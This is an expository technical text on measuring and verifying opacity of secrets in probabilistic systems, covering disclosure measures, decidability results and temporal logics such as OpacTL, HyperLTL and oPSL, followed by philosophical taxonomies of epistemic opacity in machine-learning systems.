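They apply RPSO to the dining cryptographers protocol, in which three diners use coin flips to find out whether one of them paid without learning who. In their simplified version, the first diner knows that one of the other two paid, and those two use a coin that only they can see to hide which one. The secret is opaque whenever the probability q of heads is strictly between 0 and 1, but the first diner can still guess the payer correctly with probability q or 1 − q, whichever is larger. RPSO is 1 for a fair coin and falls to 0.30 for a coin that lands heads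 90% of the time.

Two short programs show the difference between rare total leaks and frequent partial ones. Each draws a secret number between 0 and 255. The first publishes the number if it is divisible by 8, and otherwise publishes −1. The second always publishes only the number's last binary digit. The secret statement is that the published value equals the number. The first program has D = 1/8 and an RPO of 0. The second has D = 0, an RPO of 127/128 and an RPSO of 1/7.

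The near-perfect value of 127/128 depends on the choice of secret. If the secret were that the number is odd, the same program would have D = 1/2 and an RPO of 0. These measures describe how well a system protects one chosen statement, so a good score for one doesn't guarantee a good score for another.

### Leakage in bits

In information theory, the entropy of the secret is the observer's uncertainty about it in bits, and mutual information is the average amount by which the observation reduces that uncertainty. Before any signal, the uncertainty about which job ran is 0.88 bits. The original device reveals 0.27 bits of this on average, and the modified device reveals 0.87. Mutual information therefore ranks the two devices in the opposite order to the opacity check, and it is the better guide here.

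But it can mislead about single observations. On the original device, signal a raises the probability of the secret job from 0.30 to 0.44. That is closer to even odds, so the entropy rises from 0.88 to 0.99 bits, and the observer is less certain which job ran even though the secret job is now more probable. Averaging also makes the two number programs look similar. The one that occasionally publishes the whole number reveals about 1.17 bits on average, and the other reveals exactly 1.

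Smith instead proposed measuring vulnerability, the probability that an observer guesses the secret correctly in one attempt. An observer who always guesses "ordinary" is right with probability 0.70. Seeing the signal raises this probability to 0.73 on the original device and 0.9993 on the modified one.

Mutual information measures only what the observation adds, while RPO and RPSO also include what the observer already knew. If both jobs always showed a, the signal would carry no information, yet RPO would be 0.70 and RPSO about 0.58. Bérard and colleagues defend this by arguing that opacity concerns everything the observer can infer, from any source. Their measures are therefore better for judging whether a secret is safe, and mutual information is better for judging whether the display itself gives it away.

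All these quantities depend only on the probabilities that the secret is true, that the system produces a given observation, and that both happen. If there are finitely many observations, and if finite automata can recognise the secret and each observation class, a program can compute these probabilities by solving linear equations. This takes time polynomial in the number of observations and the size of the automata.

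### Exact and approximate disclosure

An observer who keeps watching can collect evidence without limit. In a streaming version of the device, the chosen job runs forever and shows a signal at every step. The secret job shows a with probability 0.9 and b with probability 0.1, and the ordinary job shows each with probability 0.5. Both jobs can produce every finite sequence of signals, so the observer is never certain which is running. But after 18 a's and 2 b's, the observer can be 99.85% sure that it is the secret job. Over time the share of a's approaches 0.9 or 0.5, depending on the job, with probability 1, so the observer's belief about which job is running approaches certainty.

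Lefaucheux's *Approximate Diagnosis and Opacity of Stochastic Systems* distinguishes three kinds of disclosure. In exact disclosure, every run that produces the observation is secret. In ε-disclosure, the probability of the secret given the observation exceeds 1 − ε, for a fixed margin of error ε. In accurate approximate disclosure, or AA-disclosure, this probability approaches 1 as the observation gets longer, so an observer who waits long enough can become as confident as they like. The value of each kind is the total probability of the secret runs disclosed in that way.

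| Device | Exact | ε-disclosure, ε = 0.01 | AA-disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Modified | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Streaming | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

AA-disclosure detects the leak from the streaming device but misses the one from the modified device, because later signals add nothing and the belief stays at 99.8%. It suits long-running systems in which small statistical differences accumulate. For a system that leaks a lot of evidence once and then stops, ε-disclosure describes the risk much better.

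### Why beliefs are harder to check than estimates

An estimate is a set of states, and a finite system has only finitely many of these. A belief assigns a probability to each state. To update a belief π after a new observation o, the observer computes, for each state s′ that shows o,

π′(s′) = Σ π(s) · P(s, s′) / P(o | π), summed over all states s,

where P(o | π) is the total probability of seeing o from the old belief. States that do not show o get probability 0.

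For the streaming device, the estimate always includes both jobs, but the belief changes with the signal counts. After i occurrences of signal a and j of signal b, the odds of the secret job are 3/7 × 1.8^i × 0.2^j, and every pair of counts gives different odds. An algorithm that lists all the beliefs would therefore never finish.

No method works for every chain, although some chains with infinitely many beliefs, such as the streaming device, are easy to analyse with a formula. Apart from the division, each signal multiplies the belief by a fixed matrix. Deciding whether some sequence of signals pushes the probability of the secret above a threshold is therefore closely related to the emptiness problem for probabilistic automata. That problem is to decide whether an automaton with random transitions accepts any input with a probability above a given value, and it is undecidable. Yin gives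 this connection as the reason why bounds on belief often lead to undecidable problems.

The same obstacle affects ε-disclosure. Lefaucheux reports that, for any ε strictly between 0 and 1, no algorithm can determine for every finite Markov chain whether the ε-disclosure is above zero. Exact disclosure avoids the problem because it needs only estimates, although there can be exponentially many of them.

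AA-disclosure uses probabilities but is still decidable for finite Markov chains, because it depends only on what happens in the long run. With probability 1, a run eventually enters a group of states that it cannot leave. Lefaucheux builds an exponentially larger chain that records enough additional information to separate these groups into two kinds: those where almost every run that enters discloses the secret, and those where none does. AA-disclosure is then the probability of reaching a group of the first kind.

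To determine the status of a group, the algorithm compares the future signals from a secret state with those from a non-secret state that the observer can't yet distinguish from it. The distance between the two states is the largest difference in probability, from one state to the other, for any set of infinite observation sequences. If the distance is 1, an observer who watches long enough can tell the states apart. On the streaming device, sequences in which the share of a's approaches 0.9 have probability 1 under the secret job and 0 under the ordinary one, so the distance is 1.

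Lefaucheux states in a theorem that checking whether AA-disclosure exceeds a given threshold is PSPACE-complete, although the paper's abstract mentions only an exponential-time algorithm and PSPACE-hardness. The related problem of diagnosis, where an engineer wants to detect every fault, is easier, since an algorithm can check in polynomial time whether all faulty runs of a finite chain become apparent in this approximate sense.

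### Systems with choices

In a Markov decision process, disclosure also depends on who chooses the actions. If a virus inside the system chooses them to leak as much as possible, the relevant value is the maximum disclosure over all strategies. A controller built to protect the secret would try to minimize disclosure.

*Probabilistic Opacity for Markov Decision Processes* studies maximum exact disclosure. If the strategy can depend on the actual state, the maximum is computable, and the paper gives a running time polynomial in the size of the process and exponential in the size of the secret's automaton. The polynomial part assumes that an automaton for the revealing runs is already available. Without one, the algorithm must also perform the PSPACE-hard opacity check. If the strategy can depend on only part of the state, no algorithm can compute the maximum in general. For some classes of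 secrets, an algorithm can still decide whether some strategy reveals the secret with probability 1, but this problem is EXPTIME-complete.

Lefaucheux, however, reports that maximising exact disclosure is undecidable even when the strategy sees the whole state. The results probably differ because the two models give the observer different knowledge. In the earlier paper, a non-secret run can hide a secret one even if the chosen strategy would never produce it. Lefaucheux's observer knows the strategy, so only runs that the strategy allows can hide a secret one. Changing the strategy therefore also changes which observations are revealing, which makes the optimisation much harder.

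Bérard, Haddad and Lefaucheux (2017) found in *Probabilistic Disclosure* that an attacker who wants to maximise disclosure never needs to randomise, but a defender who wants to minimise it may have to. Suppose the secret and ordinary jobs are equally likely and the controller has two settings. In one, the secret job shows a and the ordinary job shows b, and in the other the signals are swapped. If the observer knows the setting, disclosure is 1/2. If the controller picks the setting at random and hides the choice, either job could have produced either signal, so exact disclosure is 0. This holds even if the controller favours one setting by 99 to 1, although one of the signals then makes the observer 99% sure that the secret job ran. A defender who minimises only exact disclosure may therefore protect the secret very poorly.

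The table shows which disclosure problems are decidable when the observer knows the strategy. The results for ε-disclosure in decision processes follow from the result for chains, because a chain is a decision process with only one strategy.

| Kind of disclosure | Markov chain | Decision process, maximum | Decision process, minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Decidable | Undecidable in general | Mostly decidable |
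| ε-disclosure | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| AA-disclosure | PSPACE-complete | Undecidable in general | Undecidable |

The one easy problem for AA-disclosure is determining whether some strategy achieves a disclosure of exactly 1, which takes polynomial time. No algorithm can always determine whether a defender has a strategy that reduces the disclosure to 0.

A planner doesn't have to track the observer's beliefs if the goal is only to keep the observer from becoming certain of the secret. *Planning with Probabilistic Opacity and Transparency* (2024) builds an automaton that accepts exactly the observations that keep the secret opaque. The planner combines this automaton with the decision process and a second automaton that describes the task. The combined model tracks whether a run completes the task and whether it keeps the secret.

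## Temporal logics for stating secrecy

The procedures that use the observer automaton and the disclosure probability check only opacity. A designer who checks many requirements on one system would rather write secrecy as a formula, alongside those for deadlines and failures, and check them all with one tool. But PCTL and the older logics CTL and LTL cannot express opacity.

### Why opacity needs more than one run

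Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes single runs with operators such as X (next) and U (until). A system satisfies an LTL formula if each of its runs does, so any formula it satisfies still holds after a designer removes some of its runs.

Removing a run from a system can destroy its opacity. The two-job device is opaque without signal b, because an ordinary run also ends in a. If the designer removes that ordinary run too, only the secret job can show a, and the secret is no longer opaque. Every LTL formula that holds before this removal also holds after it, so no LTL formula is equivalent to opacity.

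CTL can quantify over runs, but it evaluates each inner formula at a state, without reference to the runs bound by earlier quantifiers. It can express that a secret run and an ordinary run both exist, but not that the two look the same at every step. PCTL has the same limitation, because its operator P adds up the probabilities of runs that individually satisfy a condition. An engineer who knows that b is the revealing signal can write P≤0[F b], and this formula correctly fails on the device. But the formula depends on an analysis done by hand, and it's useless for a device with other signals.

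Opacity is a hyperproperty, a property of a set of runs taken together. Some hyperproperties require every pair of runs to meet a condition, so a single pair that fails the condition refutes them. Refuting opacity, however, requires both a secret run and a proof that no ordinary run of the system looks like it.

### An operator for opacity

Mu and Clark, in *Verifying Opacity Properties in Security Systems*, add an operator ⊙ to a CTL-like logic and call the result OpacTL. Its formulas about states (φ) and runs (ψ) are

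φ ::= true | false | p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | ⊙[ψ]

ψ ::= X φ | φ U φ | φ R φ | ⊥ | ¬ψ

A run satisfies φ₁ R φ₂ ("φ₁ releases φ₂") if φ₂ holds either forever or up to and including a state where φ₁ holds. It satisfies ⊥ if the system terminates immediately. A state s satisfies ⊙[ψ] if, for every run from s that satisfies ψ, some run from s violates ψ and produces the same observation.

For the device, the formula ⊙[F secret] is false in start because no ordinary run produces the same observations as the run to sec-b. In OpacTL models, moves carry labels, and a state and a label together determine the next state, so the two moves out of start need different labels. The observation function maps both labels to "busy".

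⊙ compares only runs that begin in the same state, so the intruder in effect knows that state. In sec, for example, ⊙[F secret] is false whatever the signals, because every run from sec is secret. However, an intruder who had watched the device since start would still be uncertain at that point.

This also complicates initial-state opacity, which Mu and Clark list among the properties that ⊙ can express. A secret about s itself is true of all runs from s or of none, so no run could hide another. To express this property, the modeller has to add an extra state with hidden moves to every possible starting state.

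The probabilistic extension, OpacPTL, adds the PCTL operator P⋈r[ψ] and a new operator, P⋈r[⊙[ψ]]. The new operator compares r with the total probability of the runs that satisfy ψ and do not look like any run that violates it. This probability is the disclosure D. For the device, D is 0.03, so P≤0.05[⊙[F secret]] is true in start and P≤0.01[⊙[F secret]] is false.

Mu and Clark call this quantity the degree of opacity, but a high value means a large leak, so a security requirement needs an upper bound. Even P≤0[⊙[ψ]] is weaker than ⊙[ψ], because a revealing run may have probability zero. Like D, the operator does not detect the leak from the modified device.

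### Checking OpacTL and OpacPTL

The checking procedure works from the innermost formulas outwards, as for PCTL. For ⊙[ψ], it separately lists the runs that satisfy ψ and the runs that violate it. It writes runs with loops as regular expressions, such as acb\*a for a, c, any number of b's and then a. For each expression in the first list, it looks for one in the second whose observations include all those of the first expression. The probabilistic version adds up the probabilities of the expressions that have no match.

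In one of Mu and Clark's examples, the secret runs have the form acb\*a, and the intruder sees a and b but not c. A secret run with n b's has probability 1/3 × (1/2)ⁿ × 1/2. The ordinary runs always look like aba to the intruder, so they hide only the secret run with exactly one b, which has probability 1/12. The leak is 1/3 − 1/12 = 1/4, so the system fails a threshold of 0.1.

If the printed algorithm treated acb\*a as one expression, as the example does, it would count the full 1/3 as leaked instead of producing this value, because the ordinary runs do not match all of the expression's observations. It can also report a leak where there is none, when several ordinary expressions together hide a secret one that none of them hides alone. Mu and Clark state that the check is exact, but as printed it can overestimate a leak. It does not miss a leak if the lists of runs are complete.

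The method needs exponential space in the worst case (EXPSPACE), and the rest of the formula adds only linear overhead. A more space-efficient algorithm should be possible in the common case where each event is always visible or always hidden, since checking opacity for finite automata is in PSPACE.

Mu and Clark implemented the logic as an extension of PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker, and report three results.

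| System | Secret | Probability of a revealing run |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract chain with 12 states | The run ends in one of three sensitive states | 0.026 |
| Dining cryptographers | The first cryptographer paid | 0 |
| Credit card records, 12 states | The journey ends at one of three sensitive places | 0.333 |

The leak in the abstract chain consists of two families of runs with probabilities 1/96 and 1/64. Runs in the second family can take a loop any number of times, including zero, so a loop of probability p contributes a factor of 1/(1 − p). Mu and Clark's text gives p/(1 − p), which omits the runs that skip the loop, but their numerical result agrees with the correct factor.

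In the credit card example, the intruder sees payments at a station, a bank, a coffee shop or an airport, but can't tell two banks apart. Journeys to two of the sensitive places have probability 1/6 each and leave the record "station, bank, airport". No journey to an ordinary place leaves that record, so the intruder knows that the cardholder visited a sensitive place, but not which of the two. A journey to the third sensitive place doesn't reveal that the place was sensitive, because its record matches that of an ordinary journey.

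The value 0 for the dining cryptographers means only that the observer is never certain who paid, and it would still be 0 with a heavily biased coin.

Mu and Clark give no running times, and the two chains they draw have 12 states each. The case studies show that the operator can express different kinds of secret, but they provide no evidence that the tool can handle large systems.

They also sketch a measure of how fast the number of revealing runs grows with their length. It is the limit superior of log₂(1 + Nₙ)/n, where Nₙ is the number of revealing runs of length n. The measure is about 0.69 bits per symbol in an example where Nₙ grows like the Fibonacci numbers. It is 0 for the system with a leak of 1/4, from which they wrongly conclude that the system is opaque. A value of 0 means only that the number of revealing runs does not grow exponentially. The two-job device also has a value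 of 0, since it has a single revealing run.

### Quantifying over runs in HyperLTL

HyperLTL extends LTL with variables for runs and with the quantifiers ∀π ("for every run π") and ∃π ("for some run π"). Writing o(π) for what run π shows at the present step, and G φ ("always φ") for ¬F ¬φ, the secrecy requirement for the device is

∀π₁ ∃π₂. F secret(π₁) → (G (o(π₁) = o(π₂)) ∧ ¬F secret(π₂)).

It fails when π₁ is the run to sec-b, because no suitable π₂ exists.

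Current-state opacity is harder to write. It concerns what the intruder knows at each moment, and two runs that look the same up to that moment may differ afterwards. HyperLTL quantifiers, however, pick complete infinite runs at the start. Zhao, Yin and Li (2022), in *A Unified Framework for Verification of Observational Properties for Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems*, solve this by letting the system pause. They give each state a copy with the label τ, and a run can step into the copy and back again. If S marks the secret states and F₁ τ means that τ occurs exactly once, current-state opacity becomes

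∀π₁ ∃π₂. [F₁ τ(π₁) ∧ G (τ(π₁) → S(π₁))] → [(o(π₁) = o(π₂)) U τ(π₁) ∧ G (τ(π₁) → (τ(π₂) ∧ ¬S(π₂)))].

The formula means that whenever a run pauses once, in a secret state, another run looks the same up to the pause and pauses at the same time in a non-secret state. If sec is the device's only secret state, the formula is true, because a run that pauses in sec has a matching run that pauses in ord, even if the first run later shows b.

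Zhao and colleagues also have to handle invisible events, which would put two runs out of step. They build a model in which each step corresponds to one visible event and includes any invisible events around it. The model can therefore start in any state that the system can reach from an initial state through invisible events alone.

This causes a problem in their formula for initial-state opacity, which puts the condition that π₂ starts in a true initial state in the "if" part. Any π₂ that starts elsewhere makes the implication true, so the formula can hold for a system that is not opaque. Moving the condition to the "then" part fixes this.

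HyperLTL can also express requirements that a single ⊙ formula cannot. Mu and Clark describe a system with four possible secret inputs, in which the first two produce one public output and the last two produce another. Each input is opaque on its own, because another input gives the same output. But the observer always learns which pair the input belongs to, so the system violates non-interference. In HyperLTL, non-interference requires that for every two runs π₁ and π₂ there is a third run with the secret part of π₁ and the public part of π₂.

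Model checking HyperLTL on finite systems is decidable, and its complexity depends mainly on how often the quantifiers alternate between ∀ and ∃. Zhao and colleagues use this to compare opacity with related properties. One of these, strong detectability, requires that an observer can always determine the current state after finitely many observations. Its formula begins ∀π₁ ∀π₂, and an algorithm can check it in polynomial time by searching for a pair of runs that violates it. The device has seven states, so the search involves at most 7² = 49 pairs of states.

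The formula for opacity begins with ∀π₁ ∃π₂, so the algorithm must track every run that could still serve as π₂. This again requires sets of states, of which the device has 2⁷ = 128. For a fixed formula with one quantifier alternation, the memory required is polynomial in the size of the system, consistent with the PSPACE result for opacity.

HyperLTL's practical advantage is that general tools for it already exist, and Zhao and colleagues name MCHyper and HyperQube. But HyperLTL can't express probabilities, so it can't distinguish rare leaks from frequent ones.

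### Comparing probabilities in HyperPCTL

HyperPCTL extends PCTL with quantifiers over states, and a formula can compare probabilities from different starting points. One probabilistic secrecy requirement is that each signal should be equally likely after both jobs:

∀σ ∀σ′. (sec(σ) ∧ ord(σ′)) → (P(F a(σ)) = P(F a(σ′)) ∧ P(F b(σ)) = P(F b(σ′)) ∧ P(F c(σ)) = P(F c(σ′))).

Here sec and ord label the states in which the two jobs run. The device fails because it shows a with probability 0.9 after the secret job and 0.5 after the ordinary one. The modified device fails by a much wider margin, with probabilities of 1 and 0.001. HyperPCTL therefore detects the leak that opacity and D both miss. Exact equality is rarely realistic, so a designer might instead require the probabilities to differ by at most 0.05.

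This requirement is stricter than opacity. If the secret job showed a with probability 0.6 and the ordinary job with probability 0.5, and both otherwise showed b, the secret would be opaque but the formula would fail. HyperPCTL, however, cannot directly match each secret run with an ordinary run that looks the same, because its quantifiers range over states, not runs.

Checking a formula is decidable for finite Markov chains, because an algorithm can try every combination of states. A chain with n states and a formula with k state variables give up to nᵏ combinations, or 49 for the seven-state device and two variables. For Markov decision processes, where formulas also quantify over strategies, the problem is undecidable in general. It becomes decidable if strategies use neither memory nor randomness.

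### Knowledge and strategies

Adding the knowledge operator K to PCTL gives another way to write the same requirement. The formula P≤0.05[F K secret] means that the observer comes to know the secret with probability at most 0.05. For the device this probability is 0.03, the same as with OpacPTL.

If the observer has memory, the modeller must first combine the system with its observer automaton, as in the computation of D. This step can make the model exponentially larger. An ordinary PCTL model checker can then treat "K secret" as one more label. An advantage of K is that it can describe what observers know about each other. For example, K₁ ¬K₂ secret means that observer 1 knows that observer 2 does not know the secret.

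Logics of strategic ability add agents who choose actions. In probabilistic alternating-time temporal logic (PATL), the formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩≤0.05 F φ means that the agents in group C have strategies that keep the probability of ever reaching φ at or below 0.05, whatever the other agents do. Belardinelli, Jamroga and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems with Forgetful Strategies*, show that PATL can also define knowledge. They write Kₐ φ as ⟨⟨a⟩⟩>0 (false U φ), where a strategy must work from every state that agent a can't distinguish from the actual one. Since "false U φ" is true only if φ holds now, φ must hold in all those states. A designer can then write ⟨⟨controller⟩⟩≤0.05 F K_intruder secret to require that the controller have a strategy that keeps the probability of the intruder ever knowing the secret at or below 0.05.

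### Degrees of observability in oPSL

*Probabilistic Strategy Logic with Degrees of Observability* (Mu, Motamed and colleagues, 2025) presents oPSL, which extends Probabilistic Strategy Logic (PSL) with an operator for comparing runs. PSL formulas can quantify over strategies directly. The formula ∃x. φ means that some strategy x makes φ true, and P_β(Φ) is the probability of Φ when each agent follows the strategy that β assigns to it.

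The new formula ⊙ᵢ Φ means that Φ is observable to agent i, that is, no run that satisfies Φ looks to agent i like a run that violates it. The symbol ⊙ therefore means almost the opposite of what it means in OpacTL. A secret can be neither opaque nor observable, although Mu and colleagues describe observability as the negation of opacity. On the device, both properties fail because signal b reveals the secret job and signal a does not.

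The degree of observability covers such intermediate cases:

D_β,i(Φ) = P(Φ holds, and agent i can rule out every run that violates Φ) / P(Φ holds).

For the device, the conditional value is 0.03/0.30 = 0.1, so one in ten secret jobs is exposed. OpacPTL instead gives the exposed share of all runs, 0.03. The conditional value is more informative when the secret is rare, because the share of all runs is then small even if every secret job is exposed.

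In an example from Mu and colleagues, one agent sends a message and another tries to copy it. An attempt succeeds without a warning with probability 0.1, succeeds and triggers a warning with probability 0.1, and fails with probability 0.8. The sender can't distinguish a success without a warning from a failure. The message is copied with probability 0.2, and the sender can be certain of this with probability 0.1, so the degree of observability is 0.5.

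A formula can quantify over strategies to specify what a controller can achieve. Suppose the controller can run the secret job in its usual mode or in a safe mode that always shows a. The formula ∃x. D_x,i(F secret) = 0, where x is the controller's strategy, is true because the controller can always choose the safe mode. A controller that uses the usual mode with probability q has a degree of observability of 0.1q. A designer can also require the controller to complete a task, as in ∃x. (P_x(F done) ≥ 0.9 ∧ D_x,i(F secret) ≤ 0.05). *Planning with Probabilistic Opacity and Transparency* treats a similar problem as an optimisation, in which the planner maximises opacity while keeping the probability of completing the task above a threshold.

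Three details of the definitions can produce unexpected results:

- The formula ⊙ᵢ Φ compares all runs that the system allows, including runs that the chosen strategies would never produce. Mu and colleagues offer ∃x₁ ∀x₂ … ∀xₙ. ⊙ᵢ Ψ as a way to express that agent 1 can make Ψ observable. But if Ψ is an ordinary temporal formula, the strategies have no effect on its truth. Requiring D = 1 would come closer to what they intend.
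- The order of the quantifiers matters. With ∀x₁ ∃x₂, agent 2 may choose a different strategy for each strategy of agent 1, while ∃x₂ ∀x₁ requires one strategy that works against them all. Mu and colleagues describe the second in words for one of their examples but write the first as the formula.
- If Φ has probability 0, the fraction is undefined. The definition then makes every comparison that contains it false, whereas the outlined checking procedure sets the value to 1. The two disagree about D ≥ 0.5, for example. Under either convention D ≤ 0.05 fails when the secret never occurs, so a designer should explicitly allow that case.

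### What partial observation does to decidability

Model checking PATL is undecidable for agents who remember everything they have observed, even with only one agent. The obstacle is again the emptiness problem for probabilistic automata, because an agent who sees nothing can only choose a sequence of actions in advance, and this sequence acts as the automaton's input. The oPSL problem is also undecidable, even with a single agent.

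Both problems become decidable for memoryless strategies, which depend only on the current observation. Belardinelli and colleagues give the following results for PATL and for PATL\*, which lets temporal operators nest freely.

| Logic | Deterministic memoryless strategies | Randomised memoryless strategies |
|---|---|---|
| PATL | Δ₂ᵖ-complete | In EXPTIME |
| PATL\* | PSPACE-complete | Open |

A Δ₂ᵖ problem is solvable in polynomial time using a procedure that answers NP questions, and an EXPTIME problem is solvable in exponential time. Deterministic strategies are easier because there are finitely many, so an algorithm can guess one and check it. There are infinitely many randomised strategies, but each is a finite table of probabilities.

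Mu and colleagues use this fact to check oPSL. In the message example, the sender distinguishes three observations and has two actions, so six probabilities describe any memoryless strategy. The algorithm translates "some strategy exists" into "there are non-negative numbers that add up to 1 for each observation", and translates the rest of the formula into equations and inequalities over real numbers. An existing decision procedure for real arithmetic then determines whether the resulting formula is true.

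Computing the degree of observability is the most computationally demanding part. The algorithm builds an automaton for the runs that look like a violation of Φ, determinizes it, and complements it. It then combines the result with an automaton for Φ and the Markov chain that the strategies produce. The full procedure needs space triple exponential in the length of the formula and double exponential in the size of the system, which is one exponential more in the size of the system than PSL needs.

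Both logics restrict agents to memoryless strategies, but they treat knowledge differently. Belardinelli and colleagues make knowledge memoryless too, so their intruder forgets earlier observations. A system could therefore pass the check even though an intruder who remembered them would learn the secret. In oPSL, observers still compare complete runs, although agents cannot use what they remember when choosing actions.

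### Choosing a logic

The table applies each logic to the original device. The costs for HyperLTL and HyperPCTL assume a fixed formula.

| Logic | Requirement | Result | Cost of checking | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpacPTL | Revealing runs have probability at most 0.05 | True (0.03) | Exponential space | PRISM extension |
| HyperLTL | Every secret run has an ordinary run that looks the same | False | Polynomial space | MCHyper, HyperQube |
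| HyperPCTL | Signals are equally likely after both jobs | False (0.9 and 0.5 for a) | Polynomial time on Markov chains | HyperProb |
| PCTL with K | The observer learns the secret with probability at most 0.05 | True (0.03) | Polynomial time, once the states contain the observer's memory | Any PCTL model checker |
| oPSL | At most 5% of secret runs are revealing | False (0.1) | Double exponential space in the system | None reported |

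For a known Markov chain with one secret, PCTL with K is usually the most practical choice. It gives the same number as OpacPTL and works with well-tested tools, but it requires building the observer automaton first. HyperLTL is better for requirements such as non-interference and for systems with unknown probabilities.

If partial evidence about the secret would do damage, HyperPCTL is the safest of the five logics, because the other four count a secret as leaked only when the observer is certain of it. When the designer still has to choose a strategy, oPSL can express the requirement most directly, but a dedicated planning algorithm is more realistic for now because oPSL is computationally demanding and has no tool.

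## What users cannot know about a learned system

In the logics of secrecy, the observer knows the system's design but sees only part of its behaviour. People who use a learned system, whose behaviour comes from training on data, may see every input and output and still not know how one leads to the other. This is epistemic opacity, which Humphreys defines relative to an agent and a time. He calls it essential if the agent could never know all the relevant elements of the process.

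The reference to time means that ordinary opacity can end. A doctor who takes a statistics course may then understand a risk score that was opaque to her a month earlier. The reference to an agent means that two people can disagree about what is relevant. Humphreys gives the example of a step in a mathematical proof that one reader considers part of the justification and another considers too trivial to count.

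In *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, Greif reads essential opacity as a claim about the real limits on how much information people can process, not about every logically possible world. On this reading, a process is essentially opaque only as long as people have no realistic way around those limits, so a new tool could in principle end that opacity.

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel rejects Humphreys's view that the speed of a simulation helps make it opaque. Even the simplest calculation on a modern computer runs too fast to follow, but a programmer can read the code and the logs afterwards. Size is a more serious obstacle, because checking every step of a long program by hand could take more than a lifetime. Even someone who managed it might not understand how the steps interact, or how much each contributed to the result.

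### Classifying opacity by source and by level

In 2016, Jenna Burrell distinguished three forms of opacity in algorithms. A company or government may keep an algorithm secret, people may lack the technical skills to read it, or it may work at a scale that doesn't suit human reasoning. Only the third affects experts with full access.

Creel sets secrecy and lack of skill aside and divides up the opacity that skilled users face. She describes three kinds of transparency, each of which can be missing:

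- Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm a program carries out. Climate models often lack it because programmers add "kludges", local fixes that make the software work but have no basis in theory.
- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same model in two standard cosmology packages and discovered coding errors that nobody in the field had noticed.
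- Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, including the hardware and the data. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes, and no one could find such an error by reading the code.

Machine learning involves two algorithms, one that guides the training and one that the training produces. Engineers generally know the first. In a small network, they can also trace how each neuron responds to an image, so they know how the code produces the answer. But Creel argues that they still lack functional transparency, because they can't say why the network classifies the image correctly.

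The philosopher Florian Boge distinguishes how-opacity from what-opacity. In Greif's summary, how-opacity is a lack of insight into how a model operates, and what-opacity is a lack of insight into what it represents. Boge considers what-opacity characteristic of machine learning.

Mann, Crook and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems*, identify eight sources of opacity and suggest remedies for each.

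| Group | Source | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architectural | Complexity | A network with millions of parameters | Simplify the model, or explain only what matters in context |
| Architectural | Foreign representation | A network responds to patterns that mean nothing to people | Match the patterns to human concepts, or invent new concepts |
| Analytical | Missing skills and background knowledge | A patient cannot read code | Education, or explanations written for patients |
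| Analytical | Missing tools | Nobody has a way to visualise a simulation | Develop one |
| Analytical | Lacking resources | An analysis needs too much computing power | Find more, or use a less demanding model |
| Socio-technical | Epistemic dependence | A programmer relies on a library written by others | Work together, or defer to trustworthy experts |
| Socio-technical | Lost knowledge | Companies still use COBOL, but its programmers are retiring | Reverse-engineer or replace the software |
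| Socio-technical | Intentional concealment | A company protects its scoring formula | Legislation, open-source software, reverse engineering or whistle-blowing |

One suggested way to find the source of a system's opacity is to ask first whether anyone is deliberately hiding the system, and then whether it is opaque to the relevant experts. If the experts understand it, the opacity probably comes from something laypeople lack. Otherwise, the likely sources are those that affect experts too, such as complexity or foreign representation.

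### Access opacity

Facchini and Termine (2022), in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, argue that Burrell and Creel focus too much on the system's internals. Scientists who study human vision often find deep networks more transparent than rule-based models, because a network shows how something built like a brain could process visual information. A molecular biologist who wants to know how mutations cause a disease may find a decision tree and a deep network equally opaque, since neither shows the mechanism. Facchini and Termine therefore define opacity relative to the user's purposes, knowledge and abilities, and distinguish access opacity, link opacity and semantic opacity.

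Access opacity concerns the system itself. Users have access to an element if they can locate it and work out its function. The designers' secrecy, the users' lack of background knowledge, or the system's complexity may limit this access. These limits are close to Burrell's three forms of opacity. The relevant elements belong to three components: the training sample (the data), the training engine (the procedures that learn from the data), and the resulting learned model.

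A training sample can be opaque in four situations:

- The developers withhold some or all of the data, for commercial or ethical reasons.
- The data are too large and varied for anyone to check.
- The system learns in an open environment, such as the web or a public road, and nobody can reconstruct which data influenced it.
- The developers convert the data into a numerical format that people can't read and often can't convert back.

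The training engine and the learned model are computational artefacts, which Facchini and Termine describe at five levels of abstraction taken from earlier work by Fresco and Primiero. The levels don't apply to the training sample, because it is a database. The last column of the table shows the levels for a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays.

| Level | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
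| Functional specification | The functions that the system computes | The model turns an X-ray into a probability of pneumonia |
| Design specification | The procedures for computing them, usually as a state-transition system | The intermediate states between image and probability |
| Algorithm design | The rules that carry out the procedures | The formula for each layer |
| Algorithm implementation | The program | The code in a particular language |
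| Algorithm execution | The physical process on hardware | What the chip does with one patient's X-ray |

A model is opaque to users who can't access the levels of the system that suit their purposes and background. A biologist who wants to predict cancer may need only the functional specification, while a computer scientist who checks the model's reliability may need the algorithm, the program and even the hardware. Access to these last three levels roughly matches Creel's functional, structural and run transparency, respectively.

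### Link opacity

Link opacity occurs when a learned system provides too little information for a scientist to explain, predict and control the phenomenon they are using it to study. It takes three forms, depending on whether the missing information is about causes, mechanisms or laws.

Facchini and Termine explain causal opacity with Judea Pearl's three layers of questions. The first layer, association, is about what follows if I see something. The second, intervention, is about what follows if I do something. The third, counterfactuals, is about what would have followed if I had acted differently. Observational data are enough to answer only the first layer of questions.

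Suppose a hospital uses a portable X-ray machine for the 20% of patients who are too ill to leave their beds. Pneumonia is present in 60% of these patients and in 10% of the others, so the overall rate is

0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.20.

A classifier could learn to recognise images from the portable machine and give them a 60% probability of pneumonia. This is correct for portable images seen under the hospital's current practice. But if the hospital starts using the portable machine for everyone, a classifier that relies on the machine alone will predict 60% for every patient, while the actual rate will still be 20%. The hospital needed to know the effect of changing machines, which is a question about intervention.

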